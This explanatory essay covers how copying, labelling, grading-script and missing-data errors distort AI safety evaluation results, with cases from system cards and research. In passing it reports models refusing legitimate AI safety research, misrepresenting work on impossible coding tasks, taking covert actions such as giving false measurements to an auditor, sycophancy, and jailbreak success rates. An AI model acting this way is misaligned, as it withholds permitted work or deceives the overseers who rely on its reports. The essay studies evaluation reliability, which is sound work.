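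Even the numbers on the screen can be misleading. Excel can store a number as text, which looks the same but counts as zero when a formula adds up the column. Panko and Ordway report that British tax inspectors caught people using this trick to reduce their taxes, and that the inspectors wrote software to search for it. A tester who pastes severity scores from a web page into a log could do the same by accident. Every score would be visible, but the total would leave some out.

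A tidy layout can add to the false confidence. Panko describes an experiment in which people looked at spreadsheets that were short or long and well or badly formatted. They trusted the long, well-formatted ones most, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. Panko suggests that when a spreadsheet is neatly laid out but too large to test easily, people may stop judging it.

Looking at the numbers more closely helps less than one might hope. In the studies that Ko and colleagues reviewed, end-user programmers misjudged whether a spreadsheet value was correct 5 to 23 percent of the time. They were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one.

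These findings may explain why people who believe they have checked their work carefully still miss errors. Panko reports that some developers told researchers they didn't see how their spreadsheet could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing it. But according to Panko and Ordway, much of what people call testing is only looking over the spreadsheet, which mostly means looking at values.

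### Checking only the surprises

The psychologist Carl Martin Allwood observed people solving statistics problems and found that many of the errors they missed had never made them suspicious. They caught many others only because they sometimes paused to check recent work for no particular reason, as Panko recounts. A tester who doesn't pause like this needs something else to prompt a check, such as an unexpected result.

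Selective checking means re-examining results that surprise you and accepting those you expected. It can distort a set of results even if the original mistakes were equally common in both directions, because people correct more of the mistakes that lead to unwelcome or unexpected results.

Indirect evidence for this comes from psychology. Psychologists often report a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 5 percent, and they usually hope for significant results. Papers also report the numbers needed to recalculate the p-value, so readers can check it.

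Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, automated this recalculation with a program called statcheck, which researchers can also run on their own papers before publication. They applied it to 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it could read 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. In 49.6 percent of those articles, at least one p-value did not match the numbers reported with it. In 12.9 percent, recalculating at least one p-value changed whether the result was statistically significant.

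Serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant (1.56 percent) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97 percent). This was true in seven of the eight journals, and in the eighth the two rates were equal. On average across journals and years, 76.6 percent of results were reported as significant, but only 74.4 percent were significant after recalculation. The errors therefore made the published findings look somewhat stronger than they were.

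The program makes mistakes too. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier hand check of 49 articles and found that it read about two-thirds of the results. It flagged 7.2 percent of those as inconsistent, versus 4.3 percent in the hand check, partly because it applied a stricter rule to p-values written as zero. The rates for serious mismatches were close, at 1.0 and 0.9 percent. The program also can't identify which of the reported numbers is wrong. If someone types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic, the result can be flagged as a serious mismatch even though the p-value and the conclusion are correct.

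The survey also doesn't show why the errors tend to make results look significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may fail to double-check significant results because they expect them, but they didn't observe anyone checking. They also suggest that some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, which about 20 percent of psychologists in an earlier survey admitted to doing. Or researchers may make errors equally often in both directions, while journals publish more of the papers in which an error happened to produce a significant result. In *Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals*, Nuijten (2016) calls this publication bias the most prominent possible cause.

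The program also had no information about what the researchers hoped to find, and some may have wanted a nonsignificant result. The survey results are therefore consistent with selective checking but can't distinguish it from the other explanations. All of these explanations are also possible in informal testing. A tester might deliberately describe a 5.0 percent failure rate as "under 5 percent", or a company might show its customers the one log in which its chatbot passed and not mention two others.

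### What a tester's expectations do to a log

If testers check selectively, the errors that remain in a log depend on what the tester expected to find. For example, the company's log might contain four wrong labels: two harmful answers labelled "safe" and two safe answers labelled "harmful". These mistakes cancel out, so the log still shows the true number of harmful answers, ten, and the chatbot fails.

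An employee who expected the chatbot to pass is surprised when it fails, and rereads the ten answers labelled "harmful". Two are harmless, so the employee corrects their labels. That leaves eight answers labelled "harmful", or 4 percent, and the chatbot passes. Both corrections were right, but they turned a correct verdict into a false pass because the employee never looked for harmful answers among the rows labelled "safe".

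A tester who hopes to show that the chatbot is dangerous could make the opposite mistake. Suppose the true number of harmful answers is nine and the log has the same four wrong labels, which cancel out, so it also shows nine and the chatbot passes. The disappointed tester rereads only the answers labelled "safe", finds the two harmful ones and reports eleven, or 5.5 percent. The result is a false fail, although each correction was again accurate.

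People can hope for one result and expect another. Someone trying to break a chatbot may hope for a failure but expect a pass, and may accept nine harmful answers without rereading anything. The prediction is clearer for an employee who both wants and expects to launch the product. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on real evaluation logs. Researchers could do so by comparing logs with their transcripts, if the testers had written down their expected scores beforehand.

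The amount of work may also matter. In these examples, the employee has to reread ten answers, while the tester looking for missed harm has to reread 191. Testers who are short of time may prefer the quicker check and so correct more false alarms than missed harms. The errors left in informal logs would then tend to make models look safer than they are, even when the tester has no stake in the result.

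## How do copying and inconsistent labels corrupt evaluation results?

When testers find a mistake in a spreadsheet, they usually type over it. If the company's employee changes row 118 from "safe" to "harmful", the log then has the right label but probably no record of the wrong one. Large AI developers keep a fuller record. With each major model they publish a system card, a document that reports how they tested it and can run to hundreds of pages, and some list later corrections by date.

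These lists, along with mistakes that outside readers noticed, show how copying and labelling go wrong. They include only errors that someone spotted, so they don't show how often this happens in informal logs. More people also work on a system card than on a log with one author, so the errors below got past several people.

### Answers and settings from the wrong run

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, mistakenly credited that model with a quote from an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the quote the next day and corrected two typos in model names.

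The quote was in a chapter of impressions, to which employees who had been trying out the model contributed striking or amusing outputs. This was probably the chapter put together most like an ad hoc log. The correction notice gives no cause, but a labeling mistake is plausible. Pasted text doesn't show which model wrote it, so once someone has copied an answer out of the chat window, only the note beside it identifies the source.

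A copy can also become wrong when the original changes. On the same day, Anthropic corrected its summary of an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of the report. The earlier summary may have been accurate when it was written.

Two months later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners and lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic published their *System Card* (2026) on June 9 and two days later changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

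How much a wrong name matters depends on the test. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had broadly similar scores where the safeguards weren't triggered, so the difference was probably small in the three sections, which covered general capability tests. In cybersecurity, however, Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on some tests, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The same error on a cybersecurity chart would have put Fable 5's much lower scores under Mythos 5's name, making the restricted model look far less dangerous than it was.

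Fable 5 performed like Opus 4.8 on those tests because its safeguards passed such requests to Opus 4.8. According to the June 11 version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the web and mobile apps automatically switch to an Opus model when a request triggers the safeguards, as some about biology or cybersecurity do, and tell the user which model answered. A tester who copies the answer by hand but not the notice will record an Opus answer under Fable's name. Risky prompts are the most likely to trigger the switch, so a safety test could contain many mislabeled answers.

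GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, posed a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose which of several models answered each prompt, and a smaller version took over when a user reached the usage limit. Someone who entered 200 prompts in one afternoon could have started the log with one model and finished it with another.

Testers can also record the wrong settings. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic first wrote that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max effort". The correct setting was "high effort". The original wording suggested that the model did best when it worked hardest, which the corrected version no longer supported. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which had given one test a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) when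 the budget was unlimited. Anyone who repeated the test with the printed limit might have got a lower score and concluded that the model had become worse.

The number of attempts also affects the result. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it reported that the system had failed all 16 attempts at a simulated hacking exercise. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 30 attempts at the same exercise, and it succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the extra attempts. A log that records only "solved" or "not solved" would make this look like an improvement in the system.

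### A wrong number on a chart

OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 included a chart of "coding deception". The company had given models programming tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome, such as missing network access, and measured how often the models misrepresented what they had done. The chart showed a rate of 50.0 percent for GPT-5 and 47.4 percent for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that in a chart of deception rates, GPT-5's bar, labeled 50.0, was shorter than o3's, labeled 47.4. OpenAI later changed GPT-5's figure to 16.5 percent. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* notes that this matches the original bars, since o3's was roughly three times as tall. (47.4 divided by 16.5 is about 2.9.) The rates in OpenAI's system card, 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47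 for o3, also match. The chart therefore seems to have had the right bar with the wrong number printed on it. The wrong number made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3, when its rate was only about a third as high.

Another chart in the livestream had the right numbers, but its bar for 69.1 percent was only as tall as the bar for 30.8 percent. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining that "People were working late and were very tired". That may explain why nobody caught the mistakes, but it doesn't explain where the 50.0 came from. Someone could have mistyped it, copied it from another test or forgotten to replace a placeholder.

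Tech.co also writes that the charts made GPT-5 seem better than it was. The chart with the wrong bars did, by making o3 look much weaker than it was, but the wrong deception rate made GPT-5 look worse. If people mainly recheck results they don't like, someone at OpenAI should have questioned a chart in which the new model deceived users more often than the old one. Perhaps they looked at the bars and didn't read the numbers. One case isn't enough to tell whether testers check selectively, but it shows that unwelcome errors can go unnoticed too.

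Outsiders could catch this error because the chart showed the same result twice, as a number and as a bar. If the company's employee changes 5.0 to 4.0 by mistake when copying a percentage from the spreadsheet into an email, the manager who reads it has no bar to compare it with and no reason to doubt it. Corrections also may not reach every copy. PC Gamer reported that the original launch video was still on OpenAI's YouTube channel after the company had fixed the charts on its website.

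People can also copy the right numbers in the wrong order. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compares how often two models are sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users or agree with them too readily. It writes that the faster version of GPT-5 did nearly three times better than GPT-4o, "scoring 0.145 and 0.052, respectively". Lower scores are better, so this order contradicts the claim. The table below the sentence gives 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the faster GPT-5. The swapped numbers were still in the sentence after OpenAI added a chapter to the card in April 2026.

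The same thing can happen to ratings expressed in words. A chapter of the Fable 5 card rated the risk from misaligned behaviour, where the model acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low", but the summary at the front said "low". Anthropic missed this error in its first round of corrections and fixed the summary on June 25, more than two weeks after publication. This error also made the model seem riskier than the company believed it to be.

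### A label with the opposite meaning

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested whether models go along with false premises. It asked about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories, in two ways. The direct question was whether the thing exists, and the indirect one assumed it does, for example by asking how people typically apply it. Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the premise when asked directly but went along with it when asked indirectly.

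The caption of the results chart reads "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0 percent, which makes it the least honest model on the chart if the caption is right. But Anthropic writes just below that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises. A reader who noticed the contradiction suggested that the chart shows honesty rates, and found what looked like the same problem in a chart of made-up answers two pages later.

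This is very probably right, since a chart of dishonesty rates would contradict the text. The April 8 corrections don't mention the caption, which is unchanged in that version of the card. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, mentions another round of corrections on April 14 but doesn't describe them, so Anthropic may have fixed the caption then.

Other readers may not notice the problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, presents the chart as showing honesty rates of 80.0 percent for Mythos Preview, 76.0 percent for Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone who copied the caption along with the numbers would have ranked the same models in reverse.

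A reversed label turns a rate of *p* percent into 100 − *p* percent. The error is obvious when the rate is close to 0 or 100. If the company's report gave 95.5 percent as the share of harmful answers instead of safe ones, the employee would surely notice. But Haiku's 56.7 percent would become 43.3 percent, and neither number looks strange. Whatever the rates are, a reversed label also reverses the ranking of the models, so the best one appears to be the worst.

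Nobody has explained the caption, but it is easy to lose track of whether higher or lower is better. The next chart in the card shows honesty rates, where higher is better, and the one after that shows hallucination rates, where lower is better. OpenAI uses a measure called "not_unsafe", where a high score means that few answers were unsafe. If a tester used that name as a column heading and typed "no" next to a dangerous answer, a colleague could easily read it as "no, not unsafe". Two testers could also both use 1 and 0, one with 1 for safe and the other with 1 for harmful. If they combined their sheets, the total would be meaningless, even though each row made sense to the person who typed it.

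### A definition that changes

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated GPT-5 before its release. It put the model in a range of simulated environments and counted how often it took "covert actions", such as giving false measurements to an auditor. OpenAI published the results in its system card. Apollo Research later explained in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that it had adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment, an impossible coding task. The rate of covert actions there fell from 57 percent to 2.1 percent.

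The model's behaviour had not changed between the two figures. A model might submit code that doesn't work without mentioning the failure. A grader using a broad definition might call this deceptive because the user could assume that the code works, while a stricter definition might require the model to claim success. Both labels can be correct for the same transcript. These definitions are illustrative and are not Apollo's wording.

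Apollo changed its definition rather than correcting a recording error. Anthropic could fix the incorrect "Mythos" labels by checking which model had produced the results. Checking Apollo's original labels against the transcripts would turn up nothing to fix unless the checker also questioned the definition. Apollo announced the new definition and recalculated its results, so readers know why the numbers differ.

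The overall rates changed as well:

| Model | Rate in OpenAI's system card | Rate after the stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 4% | 2.46% |
| o3 | 8% | 5.12% |
| GPT-5 without safety training | 28% | 28.36% |

GPT-5's rate is about half of o3's in both columns, so the comparison holds as long as both figures come from the same column. But someone logging published results might take one figure from each. Comparing GPT-5's new rate with o3's old rate makes GPT-5 look less than a third as deceptive as o3, while comparing GPT-5's old rate with o3's new rate makes it look about four-fifths as deceptive.

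Even the drop in the overall rate is hard to reconstruct. If all 24 environments counted equally, a 55-point fall in one would lower the average by 2.3 points, but GPT-5's rate fell by only about 1.5. The system card describes its figure as a share of all runs, whereas Apollo Research averaged the rates from each environment, so the method of averaging may have changed too.

The new definition also weakened a finding about whether GPT-5 behaves better when it shows awareness of being tested. GPT-5 had originally shown signs of this awareness less often in runs with covert actions than in other runs, which OpenAI described as some evidence that the awareness affects the model's behaviour. But in the impossible coding task, many runs counted as covert and few showed awareness of an alignment test, so this one environment contributed to the pattern. Under the stricter definition, most of those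 runs no longer counted as covert. Apollo Research also improved its method of detecting awareness and found no consistent link between awareness and covert actions within individual environments. It no longer treats the pattern as clear evidence, partly because of the new definition.

A log that mixes two definitions is worse than one that uses either throughout, because the reported deception rate depends mainly on when the tester switched. Suppose a tester grades 200 runs of the impossible coding task and switches to the stricter definition halfway. At Apollo's rates, the tester would label about 57 of the first 100 runs deceptive and about two of the last 100, or 29.5 percent overall. Switching after 50 runs would give about 16 percent, and switching after 150 would give about 43 percent.

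If the first 100 runs came from one model and the last 100 from another, the first model would look 27 times as deceptive as the second even if the two behaved identically. A larger sample wouldn't help. If the transcripts still exist, the tester could correct the log by regrading all of them under one definition. Otherwise, the tester could still report the two halves separately, as long as they know which definition applied to each row.

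Readers can also misunderstand accurate scores when the grading is described incorrectly. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, but the published scores came from runs without that change.

A test can also change while its name stays the same. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used a harder version of a virology test in which questions could have several correct answers, whereas earlier cards used a version that allowed only one. Anthropic made its false-premise test harder for Mythos Preview and warned readers not to compare the results with earlier ones. A spreadsheet with one column per test has no obvious place for such a warning, so old and new scores can easily end up in the same column.

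### When graders disagree

Some answers are hard to label even with a fixed definition. A common case is the partial refusal, in which a model helps with some of a request and declines the rest. Anthropic tested how often its models refuse to help with legitimate AI safety research, and found rates of 18 percent for Mythos Preview and 12 percent for Opus 4.6. Most of the refusals were partial, with the model offering to do the parts it considered safe. If most of Mythos Preview's refusals were partial, counting only complete refusals would reduce its rate to less than 9 percent. That might or might not still be higher than Opus 4.6's rate, depending on how many of the older model's refusals were partial.

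Partial answers may also be growing more common by design. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe, general answers to some risky questions instead of either helping fully or refusing. A grader who can only choose "refused" or "complied" has to force such an answer into one of them, and the labels "safe" and "harmful" create the same problem. When the faster version of GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on a test involving exploitative sexual content, OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and found that they broke the rules but were of low severity. Two careful graders could reasonably label such an answer differently.

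OpenAI's card describes a test in which a model picked out factual claims in GPT-5's answers and decided which were correct. People who judged the same claims independently agreed with the model 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more factual errors than the people did. The test didn't measure how often people agree with each other, or how often graders agree about harm. Graders may well find it harder to agree about harm than about facts, because judging harm also involves guessing what a reader might do with an answer.

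High agreement can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. Suppose one employee labels ten of the company's 200 answers "harmful", while a colleague labels only six of those ten "harmful" and everything else "safe". They agree on 196 of the 200 answers, or 98 percent, but on only six of the ten that either of them considered harmful. The first employee's score of 5 percent is a fail, while the colleague's score of 3 percent is a pass.

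Such disagreements are differences in judgment, not recording errors, as long as the log shows who gave each label. The study of shingles answers could try different cut-offs because it kept the individual ratings. A single column of labels doesn't preserve this information, particularly when colleagues divide the work.

For example, the company's chatbot might give eight plainly harmful answers and 12 partial refusals that include some risky detail. Ten of the partial refusals are in the first 100 rows. One colleague considers partial refusals safe and the other considers them harmful. If the lenient colleague grades the first 100 rows and the strict one grades the last 100, they record ten harmful answers, or 5 percent. If they swap halves, they record 18, or 9 percent, even though neither has mistyped a label.

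## How do unchecked formulas, scripts and missing rows change a score?

A formula or script (a short program that automates part of someone's work) can score answers that nobody has read. It applies the same rule to every row, so one mistake in the rule can corrupt a whole log.

### A script that couldn't record a wrong answer

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how easily two small language models give up correct answers. They asked a model a trivia question, objected to its answer with a set phrase such as "Are you sure?" and let it answer again. A separate AI model then graded the answers with one of four words: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR.

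A script labeled each answer by first checking whether the grader's verdict contained the letters "CORRECT". If it did, the script recorded the answer as correct. But "INCORRECT" also contains those letters, so the script recorded every answer judged incorrect as correct. In an early run, the log showed 190 correct answers, ten retracted ones, and none that were incorrect or unclear. The grader may have judged every answer properly, because the error arose when the script recorded the verdicts.

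The researchers noticed the error because the log showed zero incorrect answers, yet they had read transcripts in which the model settled on the wrong answer "Venus". The log also showed a perfect score on the model's first answers, which wasn't believable for such a small model. When they later screened it on 300 questions, it got 46.6 percent right. They fixed the script by making it look for "INCORRECT" first and match only whole words. Because they had saved the transcripts, they could regrade the answers in minutes instead of spending hours generating new ones.

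The same mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet. Suppose the company's employee had used the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A formula that counts every cell containing "safe" would count both and give a total of 200 safe answers out of 200. A company that hopes its chatbot is safe might not question that result. An employee might write this formula because one that requires an exact match skips labels with a stray space, as in trial 118, and the obvious fix is to count any cell that contains the word.

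Aamir and Bin Adil found a related problem with scoring models' answers by searching for the right word. If the correct answer is Mars and the model replies "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", the search finds "Mars" and marks the reply as correct. The AI grader's labels differed from the search's in 134 of 772 cases for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. Using the grader's labels raised the measured rate at which the models gave up correct answers by about 18 and 24 percentage points. The researchers checked some of the grader's labels by hand but didn't compare them with a full set of human labels, so the true differences could be somewhat larger or smaller.

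### Right answers in the wrong format

A grading rule can also be too strict. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) in which the expected answer to one question was "$5", but the grading software rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

The example comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for faulty questions in nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, they put the results of 40 to 91 models in a grid with one row per model and one column per question. Each cell held a 1 if the model had answered correctly and a 0 if it hadn't.

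Their method assumes that a benchmark mostly measures one ability, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between success on that question and success on every other question, then averaged the results. A low or negative average means that strong models tend to fail the question while weaker ones pass it. This can happen when the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the software rejects good answers. It can also happen when a sound question tests a different skill from the rest, so people still have to read the suspicious questions.

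Reviewers, most of them experts in the subject, read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the most faults, they confirmed 42 of the 50 (84 percent). Stanford HAI presents 84 percent as the result across all nine benchmarks, but the paper gives it as the highest result for any one benchmark. The method selected the questions most likely to be faulty, so 84 percent is also not an estimate of the share of all benchmark questions that are faulty.

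The researchers also reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, without selecting for suspicious ones. About 30 were faulty, more than 90% of them because of the grading. The software compared the last number in a model's response with the answer key. It rejected "$7.00" when the key had 7, and "15.0" when the key had 15. Sometimes the last number only repeated a detail from the question.

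After the revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest in the ranking to second place. Its rank could change this much because grading faults don't affect all models equally. A model that always writes prices to the cent loses a point on every question about money, while an equally capable model that leaves out the cents loses none. Many strong models also have nearly perfect scores on GSM8K, so losing a few points can move a model down many places.

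This kind of error can make a model look safer, depending on the test. If a test measures whether a model knows how to make a dangerous chemical, rejecting correct answers makes the model look less dangerous. In a test of good behaviour, a rule that is too generous can also make the model look safer. Truong and colleagues found a question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, that a model passed if it advised consulting a professional, regardless of what else it wrote.

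Answer keys can also contain ordinary copying errors. In one GSM8K problem, Sarah raises $300 and Maryam raises $400 more than Sarah. When computing the total, the key adds 400 instead of Sarah's 300, so it gives $2,280 instead of $2,180. In a Thai exam, the answer options were wrong, probably because text-recognition software had misread a Thai seven as a similar-looking three.

Truong and colleagues recommend using this statistical method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, so someone testing a single chatbot can't use it. But a tester who reads a few of the answers marked wrong would soon find one like "$7.00".

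### Defences that seemed useless

Two small projects published findings in 2026 and then withdrew them after discovering scoring mistakes. The information about both cases comes from the projects themselves.

Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail, tested whether safety instructions help a model resist prompts designed to make it misbehave. It put the instructions in the system prompt, which a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The project tried ten attacks on three models under four conditions, for 120 trials. It first graded the answers with a program that looked for keywords and formatting, and concluded that simple safety instructions did nothing for models that already tended to comply. It then had an AI model grade the same answers.

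| Safety instructions | Successful attacks, keyword grader | Successful attacks, AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| One line | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Five rules | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Warning about common attacks | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The keyword grader counted step-by-step formatting and words related to the attack as signs of compliance, and phrases such as "I cannot" as signs of refusal. Models with safety instructions often discussed the request at length and explained why it was dangerous before declining. The grader wrongly scored many of these explanations as compliance.

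One attack required the model to reply only in a particular data format. Some models did so but entered "refuse" as the action to take. The keyword grader counted all 12 of these trials as successful attacks because the replies used the requested format, while the AI grader counted four.

The keyword grader added five false successes without safety instructions, ten with one line, 11 with the five rules and seven with the warning. Five in every condition would have left the differences between conditions unchanged. The instructions changed how the models refused, and the grader most often missed the new kind of refusal.

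Failure-First withdrew three claims, including the one about models inclined to comply. But the regraded results in its full report don't show that the one-line instruction helped the model in question. The keyword grader had counted eight successful attacks out of ten both with and without the instruction, and the AI grader counted one in both cases. The model had never been especially inclined to comply, so the instruction had little to improve. Most of the overall improvement came from another model, for which seven of ten attacks succeeded without instructions and none succeeded with the one-line instruction.

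The project cautions that its sample was small and that no comparison was statistically significant, but its significance tests use the keyword grader's labels. With the AI grader's counts, a drop from ten successes to one has a p-value of about 0.006 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, if the trials are treated as independent. That is below the project's threshold of 0.0167. The claim that no comparison was significant may therefore be left over from the original labels, like other figures that the project did not update after the correction.

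The AI grader could also be wrong. In another check, Failure-First found that a smaller AI grader it had been using graded only three of 20 test cases correctly.

### A placeholder published as a finding

In a paper posted on April 9, 2026, Venelin Videnov compared people and language models on a set of games and dilemmas. Videnov reported that both shared a "universal failure" on conflict, meaning dilemmas in which the rational choice is to put one's own interests first. Every person and model scored exactly 0.150.

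The next day, Videnov (2026) retracted the finding in *I Found a Bug in My Own Paper*. All 42 conflict sessions had scored 0.150, although they involved 11 kinds of AI model and six dilemmas. Real measurements vary at least slightly, so Videnov searched the scoring program for the number. The program had scoring rules for nine abilities but none for conflict, and it returned 0.15 when a rule was missing. That value was presumably a placeholder from an early version.

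The placeholder also lowered the overall scores of 14 model profiles by roughly three to four points each. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 50.75 instead of 54.33. The best run of Claude Opus 4.6 happened not to include the conflict dilemmas, so its score was correct and its lead looked larger than it was.

Videnov corrected the overall scores by giving conflict a weight of zero. The program treated a weight of zero as if none had been set, so it also had to be repaired for the correction to take effect.

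A placeholder in a safety log could be much harder to spot than one among conflict scores, where a long run of identical values is suspicious. Suppose the company's employee fills the label column with "safe" before starting and changes a label only after finding a harmful answer. If the employee is interrupted and skips 15 rows, those rows look exactly like rows that someone has read and judged safe, and a tester expects a long run of "safe" labels from a good chatbot.

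### When spreadsheets change or drop data

Sometimes the spreadsheet software causes the error. Excel, for example, converts the gene name SEPT2 to the date "2-Sep". In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) examined 3,597 papers from 18 journals that came with gene lists in Excel and found such errors in 704 of them, or 19.6 percent. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the genes, so readers couldn't work out the original names.

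The publicity did little to reduce these errors. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found errors in 30.9 percent of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, with no clear decline after 2016. Their rate is higher than the earlier one partly because they searched many more journals and also caught dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. Among files that journals published in June 2022, *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene names. In 2023, Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion. Excel may also store a tester's severity rating of "3/5" as a date.

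In England, a spreadsheet problem delayed the response to thousands of COVID-19 cases. According to the UK government's *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, 15,841 positive results from eight days in autumn 2020 were missing from the daily figures. The results also didn't reach contact tracers, although the people who had tested positive got their results on time.

The exact cause of the data loss is disputed. Clark (2020), a letter by the chair of a parliamentary committee, mentions reports that developers had used an old Excel format with too few rows for the growing number of results. Officials replied that the old format wasn't to blame and that some Excel files hadn't uploaded because they exceeded a size limit. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber write that the data were cut off at Excel's row limit. They compared areas with more and fewer delayed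 cases and associate the error with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. Johns Hopkins NCRC (2021), a review of the study, describes it as strong evidence that contact tracing works but cautions that an effect this large may rest on implausible assumptions about how many contacts become infected and how well tracing prevents infection. Either way, a control total could have revealed the loss.

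Formulas can also leave out rows that are still in the sheet, as the company's count did when it stopped at row 180. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year when public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found in 2013 that the spreadsheet's formula for the average left out five of the 20 countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They calculated average growth of 2.2 percent instead. The omitted rows explain only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest comes from disputed choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries.

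### Trials that produce no result

Even a complete log can contain trials without an answer. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials. The chatbot gives 12 harmful answers and 68 safe ones, and the other 20 trials time out, meaning the software stops waiting before an answer arrives. The failure rate is 12 percent if the tester divides the 12 harmful answers by all 100 trials, but 15 percent if the tester leaves out the timeouts and divides by 80.

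Either calculation can be reasonable, depending on what caused the timeouts. If the chatbot is slow and customers will experience the same timeouts, 12 percent is a fair estimate of how often a request leads to a harmful answer. If the timeouts came from the tester's poor internet connection, customers won't experience them, and 15 percent is probably the better estimate.

But 15 percent is only right if the missing answers would have been harmful as often as the others. That may not be true. Long answers take more time to generate, and a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both long and harmful. With *n* trials, *f* failures and *m* missing results, the failure rate would have been somewhere between these limits if every trial had finished:

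*f* / *n* ≤ failure rate ≤ (*f* + *m*) / *n*

The rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from 12 percent, if all 20 missing answers were safe, to 32 percent, if all were harmful. Reporting 15 percent without mentioning the timeouts hides this uncertainty.

The tester may make the choice without realising it. Suppose the log has a 1 for each harmful answer and a 0 for each safe one, and the tester calculates the rate with Excel's AVERAGE function, which ignores empty cells. If the tester leaves the timeouts blank, the result is 15 percent. If the tester or a script fills the blanks with zeros, it is 12 percent.

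The choice can also change which of two models looks safer. If a second chatbot gives 14 harmful answers in 100 trials and never times out, its failure rate is 14 percent either way. The first chatbot looks safer than the second if its rate is calculated as 12 percent, but less safe if it is calculated as 15 percent.

A similar problem arises when a model does answer but the result is neither a pass nor a fail. In the trivia study, Aamir and Bin Adil counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Llama dropped its correct answer without choosing another in 54 of 656 trials, and Qwen did so in nine of 636. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

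| Treatment of dropped answers | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total but don't count them as failures | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Leave them out of the total | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Count them as failures | 51.4% | 43.2% |

The gap between the models is about one percentage point in the first row and about eight in the last. Aamir and Bin Adil use the first method and report the dropped answers separately, so readers can calculate the other rates.

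Technical errors can make a model look perfectly safe. In a pilot for its test of safety instructions, Failure-First queried one model eight times, and every query returned an error because the free service limited requests. A formula that divides the number of successful attacks by eight would give this model an attack success rate of 0 percent, although no attack reached it. The project recommended avoiding such models in the full experiment.

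The number of usable trials can also change between documents. In its report on the full experiment, Failure-First stated that all 120 trials were usable. In a later summary, it listed the same 120 trials but stated that an AI model had graded 88 of them and that about 52 were usable. The AI grader had found 15 successful attacks, which is 12.5 percent of 120. If all 15 were among the usable trials, the rate would be about 29 percent.

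## When does a recording error turn a fail into a pass?

Most recording errors change a score without changing whether the model passes. A fail becomes a pass only when enough harmful answers are missing from the log to move the score across the threshold. Minor errors can do this together even if none could alone.

### Two errors in one spreadsheet

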